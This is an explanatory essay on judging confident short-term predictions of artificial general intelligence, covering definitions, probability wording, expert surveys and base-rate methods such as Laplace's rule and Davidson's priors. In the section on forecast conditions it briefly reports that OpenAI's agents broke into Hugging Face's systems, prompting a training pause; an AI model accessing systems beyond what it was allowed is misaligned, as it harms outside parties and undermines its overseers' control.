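# How to evaluate confident short-term predictions that AI will match human cognitive performance

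## What these predictions say and what judging them requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, such as writing, calculating, programming, planning and advising. There is no agreed definition, so a date for AGI means little unless the person who gives it explains what will have happened by then. Researchers began forecasting such machines in the 1950s, and for decades the dates they gave were far too early. Since 2022, forecasters have often made the opposite error, underestimating how fast AI systems would improve on the tests used to measure them.

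Both kinds of error matter when judging confident short-term predictions, which have become common. Here, a confident short-term prediction is any claim that an event is more likely than not to happen within about five years. This sets a low bar for confidence, so the term covers a forecaster who gives the event a 55% chance as well as one who is certain. Heads of AI companies and independent forecasters both make such predictions. A student choosing a degree or a ministry planning a budget may have to decide how much to believe them years before anyone can check whether they were right.

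### The range of forecasts in late 2026

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine open forecasts, one of which reads only "AGI 2027" and gives no probability. The list is part of an annual review of the field whose editors grade their predictions a year later.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower event for the same year. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027. SAR is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before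 2028. In August, the member with the shortest timelines, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of SAR before 2029. The biggest reason for the group's change was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic.

A week later, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took a middle position by the standards of this debate. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Mowshowitz would also be surprised, if not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 if development isn't slowed. That amounts to better than even odds of something close to an SAR within about two years, so even this middle position is a confident short-term prediction,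 at least for automated AI research.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, is more cautious. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) went through the year's evidence piece by piece. He found it impressive but less decisive than it first looks, and argued that long timelines are still possible.

Company leaders are harder to place because their statements have often been grand and inexact. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did name a year in September 2025, when he said he expected that by 2030 models would be able to do things people cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Yet he told his hosts that he could not make a confident prediction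 about 2029, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. A few days earlier he had promised that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), but it would be hard to specify what would make that claim false.

At the September launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treats these remarks as marketing.

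The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was aiming for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. The second goal resembles SAR, but a goal differs from a forecast because a company can sensibly aim for something it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive spoke in September of "exponential" development and called it a warning sign. Getting a date from a growth rate also requires an estimate of how far there is still to go. For a time horizon from the companies, one has to go back to April 2025, when *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

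A large panel of experts gives a much later date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions, was 2047.

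Not all of the 23-year gap between 2027 and 2050 is disagreement. The panel answered half a year before the AI Futures Project's update, and one of the project's members moved his date substantially in under three months that year. The predicted events also differ, since SAR concerns only AI research, while LEAP asked about every occupation that is not mainly physical. Mowshowitz lists six things that a "timeline" may be counting down to, including a particular capability, an effect on the physical world and a visible takeover by AI. But much real disagreement remains, and Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, citing limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world.

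### How to read a forecast that names a year

A careful forecaster usually spreads her probability over many years instead of settling on one, and she keeps some for "much later" and "never".

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

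The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. Both numbers describe the same belief. A headline writer could truthfully print "forecaster's most likely year is 2027" about someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen that year. The two numbers differ because the distribution is lopsided. The event cannot happen earlier than now but could happen much later, and the long tail of later years makes the median later without changing the mode.

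*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people in about 2027, and many readers took the title as the date Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. The November 2026 forecast that SAR will *likely* arrive in 2027 is a stronger claim than the old title, because it puts more than half of the probability on that year.

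LEAP's 2050 figure needs similar care because it is a median that assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives a 20% chance that it does not. Once that chance is included, the year by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived falls some years after 2050.

One way to judge a forecaster's probabilities is by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty events. If about fourteen occur, she is well calibrated at that level, but if only nine do, she is overconfident. We can't infer much about any one of the twenty forecasts from either result. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with stated probabilities, and a prediction like "AGI 2027" has no probability attached.

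A base rate is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The State of AI Report provides a small one. Its editors have graded 69 of their own predictions since 2018 and count 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Someone who knew only where "AGI 2027." was published might start from 48%. But the 69 include forecasts about lawsuits, acquisitions and whether an AI-generated song would reach the charts. Of the 18 that the editors file under research, 10 were hits (56%), and of the 10 from the most recent year, 2 were (20%). The base rate therefore depends on which cases are chosen, and I would not rely on any of these three because none of the sets contains anything on the scale of AGI.

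The last two terms are the inside view, a judgement from the details of the case, and the outside view, a judgement from how similar cases turned out. Suppose an author has two chapters left and promises the manuscript by March. Her editor takes the inside view if he examines the outline and her weekly output and concludes that March looks feasible. He takes the outside view if he recalls that the last ten authors on the list delivered eight months late on average, and plans for November. The AI Futures Project mostly takes the inside view, using measurements and models of how AI research is going now. A critic who answers that people have announced human-level AI for decades is taking the outside view. Either view can mislead, the first because it leaves out obstacles nobody thought of, and the second when the present case really is unlike the old ones.

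### Why a track record does not settle it

The natural way to check a weather forecaster is to look up how often past forecasts came true. This doesn't work for AGI because, unless one accepts Brockman's "AGI era", which has no test attached, AGI has not happened yet. Every prediction of it has therefore either missed its date or is still open.

Past misses don't show that AGI predictions will always be wrong, because the record would look the same on the day before AGI arrived, whether that day falls in 2027 or in 2090. Sceptics' record has the same limitation, since everyone who said "not by 2025" was right, including those who said it for bad reasons. Four misses by a forecaster using the same method are a reason to doubt the method, but they don't show on their own that the fifth forecast is wrong.

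Waiting for the outcome is of limited help in judging these predictions. A forecaster who gives an SAR by the end of 2027 a 60% chance also gives a 40% chance that none arrives, so its absence would not refute her. The forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it can't be scored if governments or companies choose to slow down. Some of the people closest to the technology are asking for that. Amodei's "warning sign" was a sign to slow down, and Altman, in the podcast that Sanders describes, wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself.

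Questions that resolve within a year or so have a long record, which includes the State of AI Report's 69 graded predictions. LEAP's panellists also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the best model completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The AI Futures Project also saw faster progress than it expected. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implies for November.

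Results like these show who has been following AI progress closely and in which direction their predictions tend to err. It is less clear how much the results tell us about when AGI will arrive, since someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still misjudge what those scores mean for the whole of human work.

The general mood about AI is not a substitute either. Wiblin observes that it has swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. He recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "slop" and thought they needed another decade, but two months later was calling them a powerful alien tool. Wiblin had also prepared a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, and opinion had reversed by the time he published it.

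Judging one of these predictions therefore starts with making the claim specific enough to be wrong and taking an initial probability from comparable past cases. The next step is to read what surveyed experts expect, score the people making the prediction on questions that have already been settled, and look at how well panels and tournaments have predicted AI progress. The evaluator then checks whether the tested abilities cover human cognitive work and whether current trends lead to human-level performance by the stated date. The last steps are to work out which criticisms hold up, combine the remaining evidence into a probability, and revise it when new evidence arrives.

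## Making the claim specific enough to be wrong

Anyone who grades the prediction "AGI 2027" a year from now will first have to decide what counts as AGI, and the grade will depend mostly on that decision. The prediction was published in October 2026 without a definition. In the launch essay for *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) explains three of the nine forecasts, but not this one. Benaich (2025) described AGI loosely in the previous year's edition and conceded that nobody agrees on a definition.

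Introducing the LEAP panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". People even disagree about whether AGI already exists. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that many AI companies train on, announced that AGI had arrived. Earlier that year, Todd had argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that it had not, because AI was still worse than almost everyone at some things, such as managing a project that takes more than a couple of days.

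The policy researcher Helen Toner explains that definitions of AGI now matter so much because AI's abilities are "jagged", far above ours in some areas and far below in others. AI may therefore meet one definition years before another. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, it would have met most definitions at about the same time.

### Which tasks, which people and at what cost

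The table compares six targets that forecasters use. Metaculus is a website where people forecast questions that have written rules for deciding the answer.

| Target | What the AI must do | Human standard | Physical work included? | Must be on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) | Every task | Human workers | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | No |
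| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | No | Yes |
| SAR | AI research | Best human team without AI | No | No |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | No | No |
| Metaculus's stronger AGI question | A fixed set of tests | Set pass marks | Yes, one robotics test | No |

The choice of people matters because an AI can beat most of us at a job while remaining worse than those who do it for a living. Employers don't hire at random, as Todd points out, so researchers at Google DeepMind compare AI with skilled people. They call a system "competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of that group and "expert" if it matches the 90th. A commenter on Todd's essay adds that a mathematician with good software can do far more than the same mathematician with a pencil. A careful definition would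 also specify the tools and time people get.

"Most" and "virtually all" are vague. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Toner quotes, warns that people interpret such phrases "in massively different ways". LEAP's 90% is clearer, but an AI could do 90% of the tasks in every office job and still leave each office needing someone for the rest, so LEAP's AGI could exist before any occupation had been fully automated. The length of the tasks matters too. METR reserves the term AGI for AI that can do the great bulk of non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complex projects lasting months. This excludes a system that does excellent work for an afternoon but can't stay on track for longer.

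Cost can also change whether a prediction counts as correct. LEAP allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, while HLMI and full automation both require it to be cheaper than people. An AI that did everything superbly but cost three times as much as human workers would meet LEAP's cost condition and fail the other two.

The claim should also say whether the AI must be in use or only exist. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate the first system with a given ability, which may never leave the company that built it, from its wide use and from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector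 took another two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will show the same lag, since software can spread almost instantly.

Metaculus avoids much of this vagueness by using tests. Its stronger question requires one system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), assemble a model car and reach set scores on two benchmarks. A system might pass all these tests and still be unable to hold down a job. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions, which probably makes its forecast dates earlier. In early 2026, the forecasters' median date was about 2033.

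The same label can also have different definitions. The table's definition of HLMI follows the large surveys of AI researchers, but Sarma and colleagues also list an older one, under which the AI need only carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the 90th-percentile definition of AGI in the main text of its LEAP summary, while a footnote describes beating *top* human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI in one place as able to automate all white-collar work and in another as better than top experts at virtually all tasks. An AI could plausibly do the first without the second, since most white-collar work doesn't need a top expert.

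### A gap of 69 years

The clearest evidence that the target matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The survey asked some of them when HLMI would be feasible and others when full automation of labour would be. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. For a 10% chance, the dates were 2027 and 2037.

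The gap between the two forecasts was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is strange because the two targets are nearly the same. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation means the same for every *occupation*. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. In both cases Grace and colleagues told people to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them.

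Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the other question had first considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation". Others may have ignored the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake, since their summary says full automation requires economic deployment.

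So a headline reading "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" could have used 2116 with almost equal justification. Readers can't correct for different definitions by adding years for harder targets and subtracting them for easier ones. LEAP's AGI is easier than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and a tenth of other work, yet LEAP's experts gave a later median, 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. LEAP surveyed different people at a different time, and they may not have weighed every clause of the definition.

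### Why "likely" and "soon" need numbers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

Institutions have since tried to fix the meanings of such words, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, while US intelligence agencies use it to mean 55–80%. When Lifland and colleagues write that SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, a reader can't tell whether they mean 55% or 85%. "Could" is even weaker. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI "could arrive in 5 years", which is compatible with a 5% or a 60% chance.

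Lifland and colleagues do give numbers for TED-AI arriving before 2028, but their range of 35–65% extends to both sides of 50%, so they can cite the high end if it arrives by then and the low end if it doesn't. A single figure from each forecaster would prevent this.

"Soon" needs a date, and even a year can be ambiguous. The State of AI Report makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in its next edition. The deadline for "AGI 2027" might therefore be October 2027 or the end of December, and at the current pace of AI releases, those three months could determine whether the prediction is correct.

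### Who decides, and on what conditions

In LEAP, the panel decides whether AGI exists. The experts' 80% was the chance that more than half of the panellists will *agree* that AGI exists before 2100, which differs slightly from the chance that it will exist. A panellist might be sure that AGI had arrived and still expect her colleagues to deny it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after critics noticed that it had presented predictions about what the panel would conclude as if they were probabilities of the events themselves.

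SAR has the opposite problem, because the people best placed to judge it work for the companies. When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). Naming an outside judge in advance would answer that objection.

The judge also needs to know how to run the test, including which harness to use. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with the testing organisation's own harness. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved the model's memory, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Whether a forecast that "an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3" came true would depend on which of these harnesses the judge used.

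Conditions such as the AI Futures Project's "no substantial deliberate slowdown" are reasonable, since a forecaster of technology shouldn't have to predict every political decision. But "substantial" is vague. Benaich reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that Anthropic paused selected research. If SAR does not arrive in 2027, someone could say that pauses like these had voided the forecast. To prevent that, the forecaster could write beforehand that the forecast is void only if, say, two of the three leading companies stop training new models for at least three months.

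### A forecast with several conditions needs all of them

A forecast that combines several conditions is true only if all of them are met. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions: it is good enough, broad enough, cheap enough and on sale. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they tend to be met or missed together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 80%. A detailed forecast often sounds more convincing than a vague one, even though adding conditions can't make it more probable.

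Graders find this rule hard to follow. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws *and* that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He signed an order that targeted those laws through lawsuits and funding, but the editors found no such ruling. They graded the prediction "partial", although under the rule it was a miss. Giving half credit for partials raises the report's overall hit rate from 48% to 57%.

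An older grade is harder to defend. In 2021 the editors predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the leading model's 2.44 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They graded the prediction as correct, although the model they cited missed both targets, reaching 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the leading model's.

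### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

Here are three forecasts that someone who wrote "AGI 2027" might have meant. The percentages are invented to complete the form.

1. **AI research.** By December 31, 2027, an outside evaluator with staff-level access to an AI company will publish a finding that the company's AI systems, without human researchers, would make faster progress in AI research than the best human team without AI. (50%)
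2. **Office work.** By the same date, an AI system on public sale will outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each of twenty office occupations, at no more than five times the human cost. A panel named in advance will draw the occupations at random and grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. (10%)
3. **All work.** By the same date, machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The panel will choose the five occupations it considers hardest, including at least two physical ones, and failure in any of them will make the forecast false. (1%)

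Suppose that by the end of 2027, one company has handed all its research to an AI system that it considers too dangerous to release, and evaluators have confirmed that the system outperforms any human team. Accountants can't buy anything comparable, and wiring a new house still takes a human electrician. The research forecast is true and the other two are false. If the forecast had been only "AGI 2027", its author and a critic could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether it came true.

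The research forecast could also fail while the office forecast came true. A commercially available AI might beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation the panel drew, while the best human research team still had better ideas about what to try next. Someone who believes one forecast therefore shouldn't assume she believes the other.

None of the three forecasts is perfect. The research forecast relies on a judgement about running the two teams side by side, which no company is likely to try. The office forecast would be expensive to check, and twenty occupations are only a sample. But an argument about the sample is much easier to settle than one about the meaning of "AGI". The State of AI Report's list also includes a better-specified prediction, that an autonomous AI team setting its own agenda will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power.

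### Definitions that change after the fact

A written definition is useful only if people keep to it. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when AI could build a company worth $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved. According to Fortune (2026), he added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. In August he called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In September he again declared it reached, citing GPT-6 Astra, this time without offering a test.

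More careful forecasters also loosen their predictions after making them. In 2023, the State of AI Report predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. A year later, the report broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" and counted the prediction as correct, partly because large technology companies were designing their own chips.

Critics can also move a definition the other way, so that no achievement ever counts. Forrester, a consultancy, argues that Marcus did this by shifting the debate from a published definition of AGI, which he had helped develop, to ten harder requirements from a bet. But if Forrester means Marcus's bet with Brundage, the dates don't fit well, because the two agreed on it around January 2025, months before the definition appeared that October. Still, a critic with two standards can always appeal to whichever one AI hasn't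 met, so he should say which one his forecast uses. Marcus's prediction that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)" is as hard to grade as "AGI 2027" unless he ties it to the bet. Even the bet leaves room for argument, since by his own count AI had solved no more than four of its tasks, and he wasn't sure it had solved any.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus also objects to treating benchmark scores or observable behaviour as decisive evidence of general intelligence. He may well be right, but anyone who rejects those tests for a forecast has to name another observation that would show whether it came true.

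Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It now says AGI is here, but by its own account Astra is "just barely" over the threshold for two of the three criteria, and current models meet the third unreliably. Forrester's first stage of AGI also requires only competent work in one domain under close supervision, which is far from matching people across most cognitive work.

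Forecasters sometimes have good reason to change a definition. If an AI passes a test but still fails at the work the test was supposed to represent, the test was a poor one and the next forecast should use something better. But the old forecast should keep its original wording and its grade. Someone who predicted that AI would *never* pass the test was wrong, even if passing it meant less than everyone had thought.

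## Finding a starting probability from comparable cases

Once a claim specifies an event and a date, an evaluator can ask how often similar things have happened. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of this question while on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Every member's estimate of how long the work would take fell between 18 and 30 months. A colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story to show that even an expert who knows the record may not think of using it.

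Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this error the planning fallacy. Planners who think through the details of their own project tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely problems, such as a strike or a freak storm, will delay it. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) recommended taking the outside view as well.

Reference-class forecasting turns that advice into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case in it. For British road building, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects. Planners would need to add 15% to their estimate if they accept an even chance of going over budget, or 32% if they accept only a 20% chance. When reviewers applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, they found that the promoters' £320 million was too low and that an 80% chance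 of staying within budget required £400 million.

AGI has no set of comparable cases like the 172 roads. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with almost no comparable cases, and AGI is at least as unusual. Even a publisher predicting a novel's sales has to choose whether to compare it with books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardback novels in general. A larger class gives better statistics but includes books less like the new one. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of class a matter of "both art and science".

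Sometimes it helps to compare cases by a different quantity. Two development projects may be too different to compare by cost but easy to compare by the percentage they went over budget. Similarly, an evaluator assessing OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028 could list the company's earlier dated goals and work out how late it reached each one. This would be less useful for judging an outside forecaster, who has no such goals to meet.

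### Seventy years without success

The crudest starting point uses only the fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI, without success, since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this sort of problem. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then uses the fraction of successes as the probability.

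After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2). To find the chance of success within *m* years, we first multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the two years to the end of 2028, *n* is 70 and *m* is 2, so the chance of AGI is 2/73, or about 2.7%. For five years it is 5/76, or 6.6%.

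Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains why this rule is too generous. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone in 1956 who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have started with much lower probabilities. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability" of 1/*N*. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

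Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He chose 1/300 as his central first-trial probability after looking at several reference classes. The last column below shows the result of his formula for the two years through the end of 2028.

| Comparable cases | First-trial probability | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
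| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 2.7% |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 1.7% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 1.0% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 0.8% |

Davidson considers the mathematical conjectures the least informative of these classes, even though they have the best data, because proving a theorem is unlike building AGI. He also checked that his method didn't imply an absurd number of breakthroughs. Research fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, but he expected an average of fewer than 0.5 to arrive in ten years, which suggested a first-trial probability below 1/100. He calls all his arguments for these numbers "fairly weak" and says others could reasonably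 differ by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1965 involved far fewer people and much weaker computers than a year does now. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. The other is a 1% increase in the most computing power ever used to train a single AI system. Because these are percentages, going from 1,000 to 1,010 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. This builds in the assumption that progress requires ever larger amounts of effort.

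When effort grows quickly, more trials fit into each year. In Davidson's central case, total AI research grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for research in general. For computing power, his figures imply about 59 doublings between 1956 and 2020. If the most expensive training run costs $100 billion by 2036, which is his highest assumption, there will be another 21. Those 16 years are a quarter as long as the previous 64 but would contain more than a third as many doublings.

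The choice of starting year also affects the probability. If computers before about 2000 were too weak for AGI, we can learn little from decades of failure on them about how hard AGI is to build on sufficiently powerful ones. The table shows the probabilities of AGI by 2036 that Davidson calculated in 2021.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
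| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three approaches, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of 8% and a range of 1–18%. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate would fall to 4.6% for the remaining eleven years, an average of less than 1% per two years. That figure depends on growth forecasts from 2021, including a top training cost of only $1 billion in 2036. Someone who expects companies to pass $1 billion much sooner should start with a higher probability. Even the largest number in the table, 28% over 16 years, averages only 3.5% per two years.

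A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, called the approach useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of independent attempts. He uses the formula as a convenient way to describe wide uncertainty about how much effort AGI will take. When he simulated research as several sequential steps, the yearly chances of AGI were much lower at first, but after about fifty years they were within a factor of two of his original estimates. This result depends on assuming nothing about how many steps remain, so someone who is sure that several remain should use a lower probability.

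The method is also too imprecise to distinguish between similar targets. Davidson admits that a slightly easier or harder target than AGI might not change the judgements behind his numbers. The method therefore can't show how much more likely an SAR is than a TED-AI, even though an SAR needs to excel only at AI research.

### What other comparisons imply

Sceptics often compare a new prediction with earlier predictions of human-level AI. Every one that named a date now past has failed, so the base rate is zero. Laplace's rule would give the next prediction a 1/12 chance of being right after ten failures, and a 1/102 chance after a hundred. But a hundred people who all said "by 2000" may have shared one mistake, so counting them as a hundred independent failures would be wrong. The estimate also depends on whose predictions are included. In a 2023 survey reported by Convergence Analysis, a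 research group, the median American respondent expected AGI within two years. If guesses like that belong in the same class as detailed forecasts by specialists, a few large opinion polls would outnumber all the other predictions.

Ambitious technologies seem a better comparison, but the answer depends on which ones are included. Davidson listed eleven great successes of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out everything that researchers tried to build and didn't, so it is weak evidence that AGI is due in 2031, 75 years after 1956. For the same reason, his conservative estimate gives a field like AI only a 25% chance of success in its first century.

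A fairer reference class would include every ambitious technology that people predicted would arrive soon, whether or not it did. Davidson suggested compiling such a list from predictions made between about 1850 and 1920, but left this for future research. Without a count of how many such predictions came true, we can't turn the impression that "they always say it's ten years away" into a base rate.

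Some short timelines depend on a sudden leap. AI Impacts tried to measure how often leaps occur by collecting 38 technological trends for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It measured each jump in years of normal progress. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would be 95 years ahead of schedule.

Ten events clearly moved a trend ahead by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. But on average, a trend had only about one such jump per thousand years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. It found no jump of even ten years in either of its two AI examples, which were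 the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that many people remember as a breakthrough.

If a prediction of AGI by 2028 requires a century's worth of progress in a single jump, these results suggest that the jump has a 0.2% chance or less. But the AI Futures Project's forecast doesn't obviously require one, because it starts from measurements that are already rising steeply. Progress can also speed up permanently. After a record flight in 1956, the airspeed record rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. The rarity of such jumps is therefore a good reason to doubt a short timeline only if it relies on one.

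In the same study, AI Impacts separated trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, from trends closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. It found jumps of at least a century of progress in 11 of the 16 feature trends but in none of the six that measured performance more directly. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference is a reason to check whether an AI that leaps ahead on a test has improved as much at the work.

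AI has often reached recent milestones sooner than forecasters expected, which points towards earlier dates for AGI. Suppose an evaluator found that such milestones typically arrived in half the predicted time. The LEAP experts' median of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, is 24 years away, so halving the wait would give 2038. Even this correction doesn't make AGI likely by 2028, and it assumes that experts misjudge progress across all cognitive work in the same way as they misjudge progress on test scores.

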